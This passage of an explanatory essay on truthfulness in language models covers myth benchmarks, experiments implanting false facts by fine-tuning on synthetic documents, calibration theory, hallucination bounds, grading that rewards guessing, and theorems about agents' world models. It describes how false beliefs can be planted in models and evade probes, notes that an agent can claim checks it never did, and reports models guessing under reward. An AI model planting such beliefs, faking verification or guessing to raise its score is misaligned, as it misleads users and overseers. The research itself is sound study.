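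The new version has a similar weakness. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that picks the true answer 68.9% of the time from six features of the answers' wording, again without the question. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Such cues are unlikely to explain scores of 97%, but those scores may somewhat overstate how well models reject misconceptions.

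Larger models no longer tend to be less truthful. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found that larger models usually beat smaller ones from the same family, and suggests that post-training may be part of the reason. Amin (2026) reports in *Lying Is Just a Phase* that, among 63 base models, TruthfulQA scores in most families fell with size up to a threshold and then rose. The threshold ranged from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters, and some families trained on carefully selected text showed no fall at all. This is weak evidence, because some families contain only three or four models. If it holds up, post-training can't be the whole explanation. Larger base models may be better at inferring when a question calls for the kind of source that corrects a myth instead of repeating it.

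### Which false facts take hold

Researchers can also add a falsehood to a trained model and test whether it persists despite what the model learned before. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 falsehoods. For each one, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the falsehood as true. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on each set of documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

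The researchers tested whether the model used the false claim in related tasks and whether it defended it when challenged. One copy had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In other tests, they warned a model that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns.

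They also used probes. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model and trained probes specifically to separate them. They then tested each probe on a fact left out of its training. The results depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

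| Kind of falsehood | Example | Survived challenges? | Stricter probe detected it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
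| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less often | Yes |

A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Even if the stricter probe detects a claim, that does not prove the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have responded to traces of those words.

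The probability that the model gave to a false option before fine-tuning was a good predictor of whether it would learn the falsehood, and explained about 60% of the variation in most of the tests. The model typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to learn a plausible falsehood, and more documents than that continued to help it learn obvious ones.

In Slocum and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, consistency mattered more than how credible the source seemed. Documents taught the model a claim much more effectively when they agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no difference. This seems to conflict with the finding that models learn more from newspapers than from novels, but in that experiment two sources gave conflicting answers to the same question. In Slocum and colleagues' data,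 every document about the claim supported it, so there was little to gain from comparing sources.

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Longer reasoning did almost nothing to remove the falsehoods, and the model rarely changed an answer it had settled on early in its reasoning. False facts that appeared only in the prompt were much less durable. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt facts listed in the prompt, and found that these models also abandoned the facts under pressure more easily than models fine-tuned on documents about a single fact.

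These results suggest that what a model has already learned makes it resist some falsehoods, but they don't show that it resists them because they are false. The training text often directly contradicts an inverse cube law of gravity, and the law also conflicts with what the text says about orbits and tides. If only the frequency of contradiction matters, a model would resist the correction of a widespread myth just as strongly. Truth has an advantage over an isolated myth if conflict with other facts matters too.

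Krestnikov found a hint that such conflicts matter. In one experiment, the problems with a coherent false rule included calculations that checked the result. The 86-million-parameter models then preferred the correct solution in 60.5% of pairs, compared with 51.4% without the checks. Krestnikov did not measure the corrected share in this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a real preference for the truth.

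## Calibrated confidence as a by-product of prediction

Log loss rewards honest probabilities whatever the frequencies in the text, not only when correct and wrong solutions are equally common. Suppose a share q of texts continue a passage with one particular token. A model that gives this token a probability of p has an average loss, counting every other continuation as a single alternative, of

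−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. If q is 0.6, the loss is 0.673 at p = 0.6, 0.696 at p = 0.7 and 1.848 at p = 0.99. Many other scores lack this property. If a model earned p points when the token appeared and 1 − p points when it didn't, it would do best to claim certainty about anything more likely than not.

Log loss pushes a model towards calibration over tokens, where the tokens it gives a 70% probability come next about 70% of the time.

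### From tokens to claims

A user who wants to know how sure a model is cares about its confidence in a claim, however the claim is worded. When asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of "It's" as the first token mostly reflects phrasing. The model's confidence that the capital is Paris is the total probability of every answer with that meaning, and each answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

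A model can be calibrated over tokens but not over claims. Some of the tokens to which it assigns 70% probability determine what it claims, but many affect only the wording, so overconfidence about facts could cancel out underconfidence about wording. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an extreme case. Old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated over tokens, yet they mostly produce gibberish.

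Early studies of confidence often avoided the problem by using multiple-choice questions, where a single token such as "B" is the whole answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, the researchers had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The results were encouraging, and they improved when the model first saw several of its own attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer. The trained models predicted this well, and the ability partly generalized to new kinds of task, but their confidence on those tasks was poorly calibrated. This last method trains for truth, because the training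 signal depends on whether answers are correct. The multiple-choice result is the one that looks like a by-product of prediction, and it left open whether models would also be well calibrated when answering in their own words.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of when a language model should be semantically calibrated. They sample 50 answers to a question at temperature 1 and group those that mean the same thing. If 35 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the leading answer is Paris and the model's confidence in it is 70%. The model is semantically calibrated if the leading answer is correct for 70% of the questions on which its confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

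This definition covers only the leading answer, and it concerns how a model's answers are distributed over repeated attempts. A model may be calibrated in this sense and still give a poor estimate when asked how sure it is.

### Why miscalibration wastes loss

Take all the questions on which a model's confidence is c, and let a be the share of them on which the leading answer is correct. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by the same factor, e^τ, and rescale so that the probabilities of all possible answers again add up to 1. The average loss on these questions changes by

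ln(c e^τ + 1 − c) − aτ.

The loss curve is bowl-shaped, and its slope at τ = 0, where no adjustment has been made, is c − a. If c equals a, the curve's lowest point is at τ = 0, so any adjustment raises the loss. If c and a differ, some adjustment lowers it.

Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but only 60% of its leading answers are correct. It can lower its confidence to 60% by multiplying the probability of each wording of the leading answer by 9/14 and rescaling:

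- on the 60% of questions where the leading answer is correct, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6) ≈ 0.154;
- on the other 40%, the loss falls by ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.288.

Log loss falls by an average of 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 ≈ 0.023 nats per question, where a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms. The model has learned no new facts, and its leading answers have not changed.

That is a small saving, about 0.033 bits, but the truth bit that Ravfogel and colleagues' small network learned to encode was worth even less when false texts were very rare. The saving shrinks quickly as the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows. A model that is 61% confident and 60% correct could save only about 0.0002 nats, so one would expect training to produce approximate calibration at best.

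Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no adjustment from a given family lowers its loss. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for adjustments like the one above, where the factor may depend on the model's confidence but on nothing else about the question. They also prove that a model close to having one property is close to having the other.

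### What the model has to foresee

The theorem doesn't prove that training will find these reductions in loss. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that if a simple, easily learned change would have lowered the loss, the model has already learned it during pre-training. This is much weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible model. Earlier work by Błasiok and colleagues partly supports the assumption by proving a related result about what slightly larger networks can represent.

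Another question is whether the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can't scale down a finished answer. It has to lower the probability of "Paris" at the second token if the answer starts with "It's", and at the first token if the answer starts with "Paris". How much to lower it depends on the model's confidence in Paris across all the wordings. The model must therefore estimate how likely it is to answer Paris before it writes anything, but it doesn't need to represent whether Paris is correct.

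Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model has these forecasts of its own answer at every point in a sentence, a small extra circuit is enough to make the adjustment. This does not prove that training would produce the circuit, so this link also remains a conjecture.

| Step in the argument | Status |
| --- | --- |
| A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no confidence adjustment lowers its loss | Proved |
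| Pre-training leaves no easily learned improvement unused | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker relative |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model can foresee the spread of its own answers | Conjectured, with a proof that a small circuit could carry it out |

The theory leads to three predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reasoning step by step can break calibration, because a model can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it. Reinforcement learning and preference training can also break calibration, because they replace log loss with a different score.

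### Tests on real models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their four datasets contain grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), maths problems mostly at competition level (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure factual questions (SimpleQA). Five worked examples in every prompt showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or after step-by-step reasoning. A second language model grouped the answers by meaning where simple text matching wasn't enough.

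| Model and style of answer | Calibration required by the theory? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base, a few words | Yes | Calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Base, full sentence | Yes | Calibrated in nearly all tests |
| Base, step by step (maths only) | No | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, a few words or a sentence | No | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, step by step (maths only) | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on the harder problems |

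Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest ones, although they answered far fewer questions correctly. A small model can be well calibrated if its answers vary widely on questions it can't answer correctly. The multiple-choice studies found that calibration improved with size, so the two kinds of calibration may have different causes.

Base models that reason step by step are underconfident because their errors vary from one attempt to the next. If such a model tries a grade-school problem 50 times, the correct answer might appear 30 times, with the other 20 attempts scattered across different wrong answers. The model's confidence is then only 60%, but its most common answer is almost always right on problems like this. Independent errors cancelled out in the same way in the chess models, which let them beat the players they had learned from.

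The first prediction is the informative one because it could easily have failed. The other two are only that calibration may break, so a calibrated reasoning model would not have refuted them. Nakkiran and colleagues also ran a sharper test using five Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K. They added a small set of trainable parameters to each model and trained these to produce, straight from the question, the final answers the original model would have given. The original model was well calibrated where this was easy and poorly calibrated where it was hard. Most of the hard cases were the step-by-step ones, so the test partly repeats the earlier contrast. But one hard case involved no reasoning: the smallest model was hard to predict and poorly calibrated when answering in full sentences.

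The theory may also explain why language models differ from image classifiers, which are often badly overconfident. Developers of language models watch the loss on text held out from training and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often care only about accuracy and keep training after the loss on new images starts to rise.

### Why preference training breaks calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training: the base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning, and a version with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning uses log loss, as pretraining does, while DPO trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred one over the rejected one. The base and supervised versions were both fairly well calibrated, and the DPO version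 was significantly worse. Turning a text predictor into an assistant therefore need not destroy calibration, and the move away from log loss looks like the likelier cause of the decline. However, the comparison covers a single family of models, and the DPO stage brought in new data as well as a new loss.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had also shown that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. Both Kalai papers reprint the report's charts.

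Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and its evidence favours one answer by 60 to 40. If it samples answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it is right 60% of the time. Training for reward therefore pushes it towards always giving the first answer. Once it does, all 50 samples agree, and the measured confidence is 100%.

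The model may still contain information about how doubtful the answer is, even though its samples no longer show it. Overconfidence by this measure therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost this information. Human approval can also affect what models assert in other ways.

### Calibrated to the text

Under the theory, a model's confidence should match the text it learned from. Suppose that 80% of the texts that discuss cracking your knuckles say it causes arthritis, and 20% say it doesn't. If nothing else distinguishes the texts, log loss is lowest when the model gives the myth a probability of 0.8. A model that gave it 0.2 instead would be closer to the truth, but its loss would be 0.83 nats higher on average each time the subject came up, about 37 times the saving in the earlier example.

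A model can reach 80% confidence in an answer in two ways. In the first, the texts agree but the model has learned them imperfectly. For example, it may have only partly learned that someone was born in Lyon, and so assign Lyon a probability of 80%. Over many such questions, it is right about 80% of the time. If the texts are accurate, a model calibrated to them is also calibrated to the truth.

In the second case, the model has learned the texts perfectly but the texts disagree, so calibration to the text guarantees nothing about truth. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, 80% of texts give the same answer. A calibrated model has 80% confidence in that answer every time. It is never right if those answers are myths, and always right if they are correct and the remaining texts contain scattered mistakes.

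Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that their theory strictly applies only to questions drawn from the training text. They argue that pre-training covers so much that models behave as if they had trained on datasets like TriviaQA. They expect this to fail on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve popular misconceptions, but they did not test it.

Their prompts may also have helped calibration, because five correct answers in a row suggest a quiz or an answer key. To predict the next answer, the model should then go by how often each answer appears in texts of that kind. If only 10% of quizzes repeat the knuckle myth, a model that recognises a quiz should give the myth a probability of 10%, even if it is more common elsewhere. Calibration would then depend partly on how well the model infers what kind of source it is continuing.

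Calibration is also weaker than truth-tracking in one respect. Kalai and Vempala point out that a forecaster who always announces the yearly average chance of rain is perfectly calibrated. Nobody could use that forecast to tell which days will be wet. A model's confidence tracks the truth only to the extent that it is higher on the questions the model gets right than on those it gets wrong.

### Why calibrated models state falsehoods

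In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The variation across many such answers would show the model's uncertainty, but each answer by itself looks like a statement of fact.

Kalai and Vempala showed how often a calibrated model must produce such falsehoods, even when it learns from error-free text. They consider arbitrary facts, which no one could work out from a rule. Their example is a post about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday.

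The argument starts from a method for estimating how much of the world a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing. If half the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, then about half of the next facts to arrive will be new. A calibrated model has to match this. It must give about half its probability to facts of this kind that it has never seen, since that is how often new ones turn up in real text. But it has no way to tell the unseen truths from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, so almost everything it produces in that half will be false. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text, and provided that no unseen fact is far more likely than the rest,

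hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. With a million documents, 7/√n is 0.007.

The bound applies to fewer mistakes than the paper's title suggests. It doesn't explain why models invent book titles, because a well-known book appears in many documents. It also doesn't explain arithmetic errors, because a rule determines the answer. Such mistakes must have another cause, such as limited capacity.

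In the later paper, Kalai and colleagues derive a more general bound by comparing writing with judging. Take a set V of valid statements and a much larger set E of plausible errors. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked evenly from E. Use the language model as the judge, which accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. If the judge is wrong on a share e of the items, then

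share of errors in the model's own text ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model would write the statements the judge accepts and how often those statements occur in the training text.

The judge can fail in two ways, and both lead to false text. It can accept an error, which means the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|. It can also reject valid statements, which means the model gives too little probability to things that people write. If δ is small, the missing probability must have gone to other rejected statements, and nearly all of those are errors because there are so few valid statements.

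The bound can be almost exact. The model that gives every possible birthday a probability of 1/365 puts each date below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them, including the true one, and is wrong on half the test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least 363/364, and the actual rate is 364/365.

Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the log loss as one scales the probabilities of the accepted statements up or down, so if δ is large, a simple rescaling would lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain semantic calibration. The pressure to lower the loss makes a base model's confidence informative, but it also makes the model produce false statements about facts it hasn't learned.

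The general bound covers errors that occur because a model is too weak for a task, as well as errors from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave answers of two or three in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and reached the correct answer of one.

Neither paper concludes that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. But it would predict text very badly, because people who write about someone's birthday usually give the date. A model has to give up some calibration to the text to stop inventing facts, and post-training can make that change.

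### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training has reduced hallucination but not eliminated it. Kalai and colleagues blame how developers measure progress. Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than one that has the same knowledge but admits when it is uncertain.

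"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, though its rubric may rate such a reply below a passable answer that contains invented details.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions and take off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer:

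| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for answering | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that existing benchmarks should state a confidence target, the level of confidence above which a model should answer given the penalty for errors. A separate hallucination test would have little influence while dozens of other tests reward guessing. Stating the target also makes the grading fair. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model or a bold one could score better depending on which penalty the grader chose, whereas a calibrated model that knows the target can do well at any target.

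The calculation about guessing is sound, but its practical importance is harder to judge. Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of benchmarks, but report no experiment showing that a change in grading made a trained model guess less. Benchmarks affect models only to the extent that developers train on similar scores or use benchmark scores to choose between models. *TruthRL* changes the grading in training itself, scoring an abstention above a wrong answer.

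### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately from knowledge. In *AA-Omniscience*, its researchers Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. In October 2026, the firm replaced it with a harder version that leaves out questions most models could answer. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined.

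Leading models differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4%. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, even though only one other model answers more of the questions correctly.

Knowledge doesn't explain the difference. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%. On the earlier version of the test, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April 2026, at 57%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) put its hallucination rate at 86%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen only modestly. This suggests that the newer model was much more willing to decline to answer.

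A model can have a high rate even when most of its answers are true. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore gets about 12% wrong, and its rate is over 50% because that is more than half of the 21% it fails to answer correctly. A model that got only 30% right and had a rate of 20% would give more wrong answers, at 14%. A low rate doesn't show good calibration either, since a model could achieve it by declining questions that it would have got right.

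The firm's own leaderboard gives some credit for declining to guess. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucination another 5%. For a model that answers half the questions correctly and a quarter incorrectly, those weights make one more guess worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above two thirds, whereas any chance above zero would be enough under ordinary grading.

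## Agents rewarded for completing tasks

Language models increasingly work as agents, taking a series of actions, such as editing and running code, to complete a task. Developers can reward an agent for the result without checking whether anything it writes along the way is true. The simulations of red and green resources suggested that accuracy is most useful when many goals depend on the same facts. Two theorems by researchers at Google DeepMind go further, giving conditions under which any agent that succeeds often enough must have information about how its environment works.

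### How choices reveal probabilities

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment with a finite number of states. In state s, taking action a leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model is a set of estimates of these probabilities. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other, though perhaps only after many attempts.

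A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences. In one of their examples, a robot must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that on every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It assumes nothing about the agent's design or training. One can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

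|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To see how the proof works, imagine a robot with a lever that starts a pump 30% of the time. An observer who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal that it can reach in two ways:

- press the red button, then pull the lever ten times and start the pump at most r times;
- press the blue button, then pull the lever ten times and start the pump more than r times.

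The robot can't influence how often the lever works, so its chance of success depends on which button it presses.

| r | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with blue | Better button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Blue |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect agent switches from blue to red at r = 3, which is correct only if the lever works between about 26% and 36% of the time. With 100 pulls instead of ten, the range narrows to 29.6% to 30.6%. The observer needs to see only the first button press for each r, and can repeat the procedure for every other state, action and outcome. The robot's choices track the truth in Nozick's sense, because a competent robot would have switched at r = 6 if the lever had worked 60% of the time.

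A less competent agent's choices reveal less. For example, a robot that achieves only half the best possible chance of success might press the wrong button when r is 2 or 3, though not when it is 1 or 4. Longer goals can make up for this. When P is 0.3, the theorem limits the error to 0.069 for an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 100, and to about the same, 0.065, for a much less reliable agent with δ = 0.9 and n = 1,000.

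Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's assumption. The estimates were still good on average and improved as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

### Why robust agents need to know causes

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved a related theorem about agents that must cope with changes in their environment. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and some of the variables. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by forcing a river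 to flood whatever the weather. The agent is told about the intervention before it decides.

The theorem mainly assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, and that the best decision depends on the probabilities. Suppose an agent decides optimally under every intervention that changes variables separately, and under every random mixture of such interventions. Its decisions then determine the diagram and the probabilities for every variable that influences utility, except in a few finely balanced environments. If the agent falls slightly short of the best expected utility, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered diagram may omit weak causal links.

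This proof also uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent must decide whether to move a warehouse's stock upstairs, which costs 2. If it leaves the stock downstairs and there is a flood, it loses 10. An observer wants to know p, the chance that heavy rain causes a flood. The observer tells the agent that there will be heavy rain with probability q, and that otherwise a barrier will prevent any flood. Leaving the stock downstairs has an expected cost of 10pq, so the agent should move it when q is above 0.2/p. If the agent switches at q = 0.4, then p is 0.5.

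Similar tests might show that the chance of a flood is 0.05 without heavy rain and 0.14 when nobody intervenes. Heavy rain therefore makes floods more likely. The chance of heavy rain, w, is 0.2, because 0.5w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.14. The general proof also works backwards from utility, finding one unknown probability at a time.

An agent that had learned only correlations would fail some of these tests. For example, if umbrella sales usually rise before a flood, the agent might move the stock upstairs when it hears that a shop is giving umbrellas away. An agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment doesn't need this kind of causal knowledge. As Richens and colleagues point out, it can plan from the probabilities of what follows each action, and those probabilities often don't determine which of two simultaneous variables causes the other.

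The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment excludes most of what people call agents. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result without this assumption.

### What an agent can do without knowing

These results depend on what the agent has to achieve. If every goal concerns only the next step, the agent just needs to know which action is most likely to work. A robot choosing between two levers can act perfectly without knowing whether the better one works 90% or 40% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent's behavior gives no useful limits on the probabilities in this case.

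Pursuing a single long-term goal also requires little knowledge of the environment. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much an observer learns about an unknown environment from seeing the best policy for one reward function. If the environment has n states and m actions, and all possible environments are initially equally likely, the observer learns n log₂ m bits. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, but the observer learns only about 46 bits. This amount is the same for every reward function that values some states more than others. An agent that is excellent at one task could therefore know almost nothing else about its environment.

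The agent also doesn't need to keep track of facts that make no difference to its choices. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has to work out from experience which environment it is in. If it comes to identical junctions in two towns and has to turn left in one and right in the other, its memory at the junction must differ between the towns. Suppose the correct turn is worth 10 more than the wrong one, and the agent always reaches the junction and averages at most 1 below the best possible result. Then, ignoring any discounting of later rewards, an observer who saw only the agent's memory could name the town at least 90% of the time. If the same turn works in both towns, the agent doesn't need to distinguish them, however much they differ in other ways.

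Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that an agent is under little pressure to identify the better of two bets when their odds are close. If one bet wins 75% of the time and the other 25%, an agent that picks the worse bet 3% of the time has 98% of the best possible chance of winning. If the bets win 51% and 49% of the time, the agent can pick the worse one half the time and still have about 98% of the best possible chance. Nayebi concludes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

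The theorem about general agents also gives only a weak guarantee for rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, its error bound is 0.0047 when δ = 0.1 and n = 100, which is nearly five times the probability.

We should expect agents that follow instructions to have at most a partial model of the world. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that achieve a range of aims given in language must have partial models that cover the states and actions relevant to those aims.

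### Does the agent use the model?

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) published the result about general agents under another title, *General agents need world models*. The proof establishes only that an observer can calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices, although both titles suggest that the agent has something like a map inside it. A huge table listing the right button for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that an agent uses its model to plan.

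The post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes this objection to the 2024 theorem and adds that the recovered model depends on the observer's choice of variables. An observer who describes people's health in terms of sodium intake and blood pressure would get a different diagram from the same agent than one who uses dietary habits and life expectancy. The objection is right about internal structure, but it matters less for truth-tracking because the agent's choices still vary with the facts.

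Another objection in the post is that real agents must detect changes through their senses, whereas the theorem assumes they are given a description of each intervention. One of the paper's authors replied that coping with an unknown change is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must also have learned the causal model. That seems correct, but without the description, the assumption of near-perfect performance is even harder to meet. Yamin and colleagues avoid the problem by asking what the agent must remember when nobody tells it which environment it is in.

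Other extensions relax the assumption that the agent sees everything and always makes the same choice in the same situation. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proves that agents that randomize their actions must still learn about their environment if they achieve more than half the best possible chance of success. Nayebi requires good performance only on average, rather than on every goal, which is more realistic.

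None of this shows that training will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent for success in many environments gives it an incentive to learn their causal structure, but that the agent can't learn this structure if its training data don't determine it.

### Checking that nobody rewarded

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) on maths problems. It started with a base model and used reinforcement learning, without first training the model on worked solutions. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in a fixed format. During training, the model began to go back over its steps and try other approaches.

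The reward is a truth objective only for the final answer, which a program compares with the correct one. No one scored the checking, a derived behaviour that can spread because it leads to more correct answers. Suppose a model's first attempt is right 60% of the time, and checking corrects half the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones. The model is then right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% of the time. If it instead discarded right and wrong answers equally often and made a fresh attempt, it would still be right only 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours checks that respond to real mistakes.

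Rewarding task completion doesn't remove checks that do nothing. A model can write that it has verified a step when it hasn't, and it loses no reward for this unless the developers penalise length. The base model had already learned from text in which people correct themselves, so reinforcement learning may have mostly strengthened an existing ability to check its work.

### Does accuracy spread to other facts?

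Checking its work helps a model with most problems that require several steps. It helps much less with recalling someone's birthday, because the model has nothing to check its answer against. Maths and programming tasks also depend on few facts of this kind. Training on these tasks should therefore improve reasoning in other subjects more than it improves factual recall.

Early results for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were discouraging. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o3 gave false answers 33% of the time, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1, according to OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini. But o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI explained both increases by saying that o3 makes more claims overall.

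Later models show that reasoning doesn't have to lead to so many errors. But the differences between models on SimpleQA and Artificial Analysis's test depend heavily on how willing each model is to answer, so they are weak evidence about whether training on verifiable tasks improves factual knowledge. To show that it does, researchers would have to compare the same model before and after the training while keeping its willingness to answer constant.

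The evidence about willingness to answer is better. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems with a reward for correct answers. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, then tested them on questions that have no answer, such as maths problems with a key number missing. After training, all four models were less likely to say "I don't know". On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said this 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

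The reward encouraged guessing, as most benchmarks do, because every training problem had an answer. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for saying "I don't know" to those, the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed sharply:

| Test after training | Ordinary problems only | With 10% unanswerable problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanswerable maths, written by people: "I don't know" | 8% | 85% |
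| Unanswerable maths, written by a model: "I don't know" | 2% | 90% |
| Unanswerable factual questions: "I don't know" | 9% | 99% |
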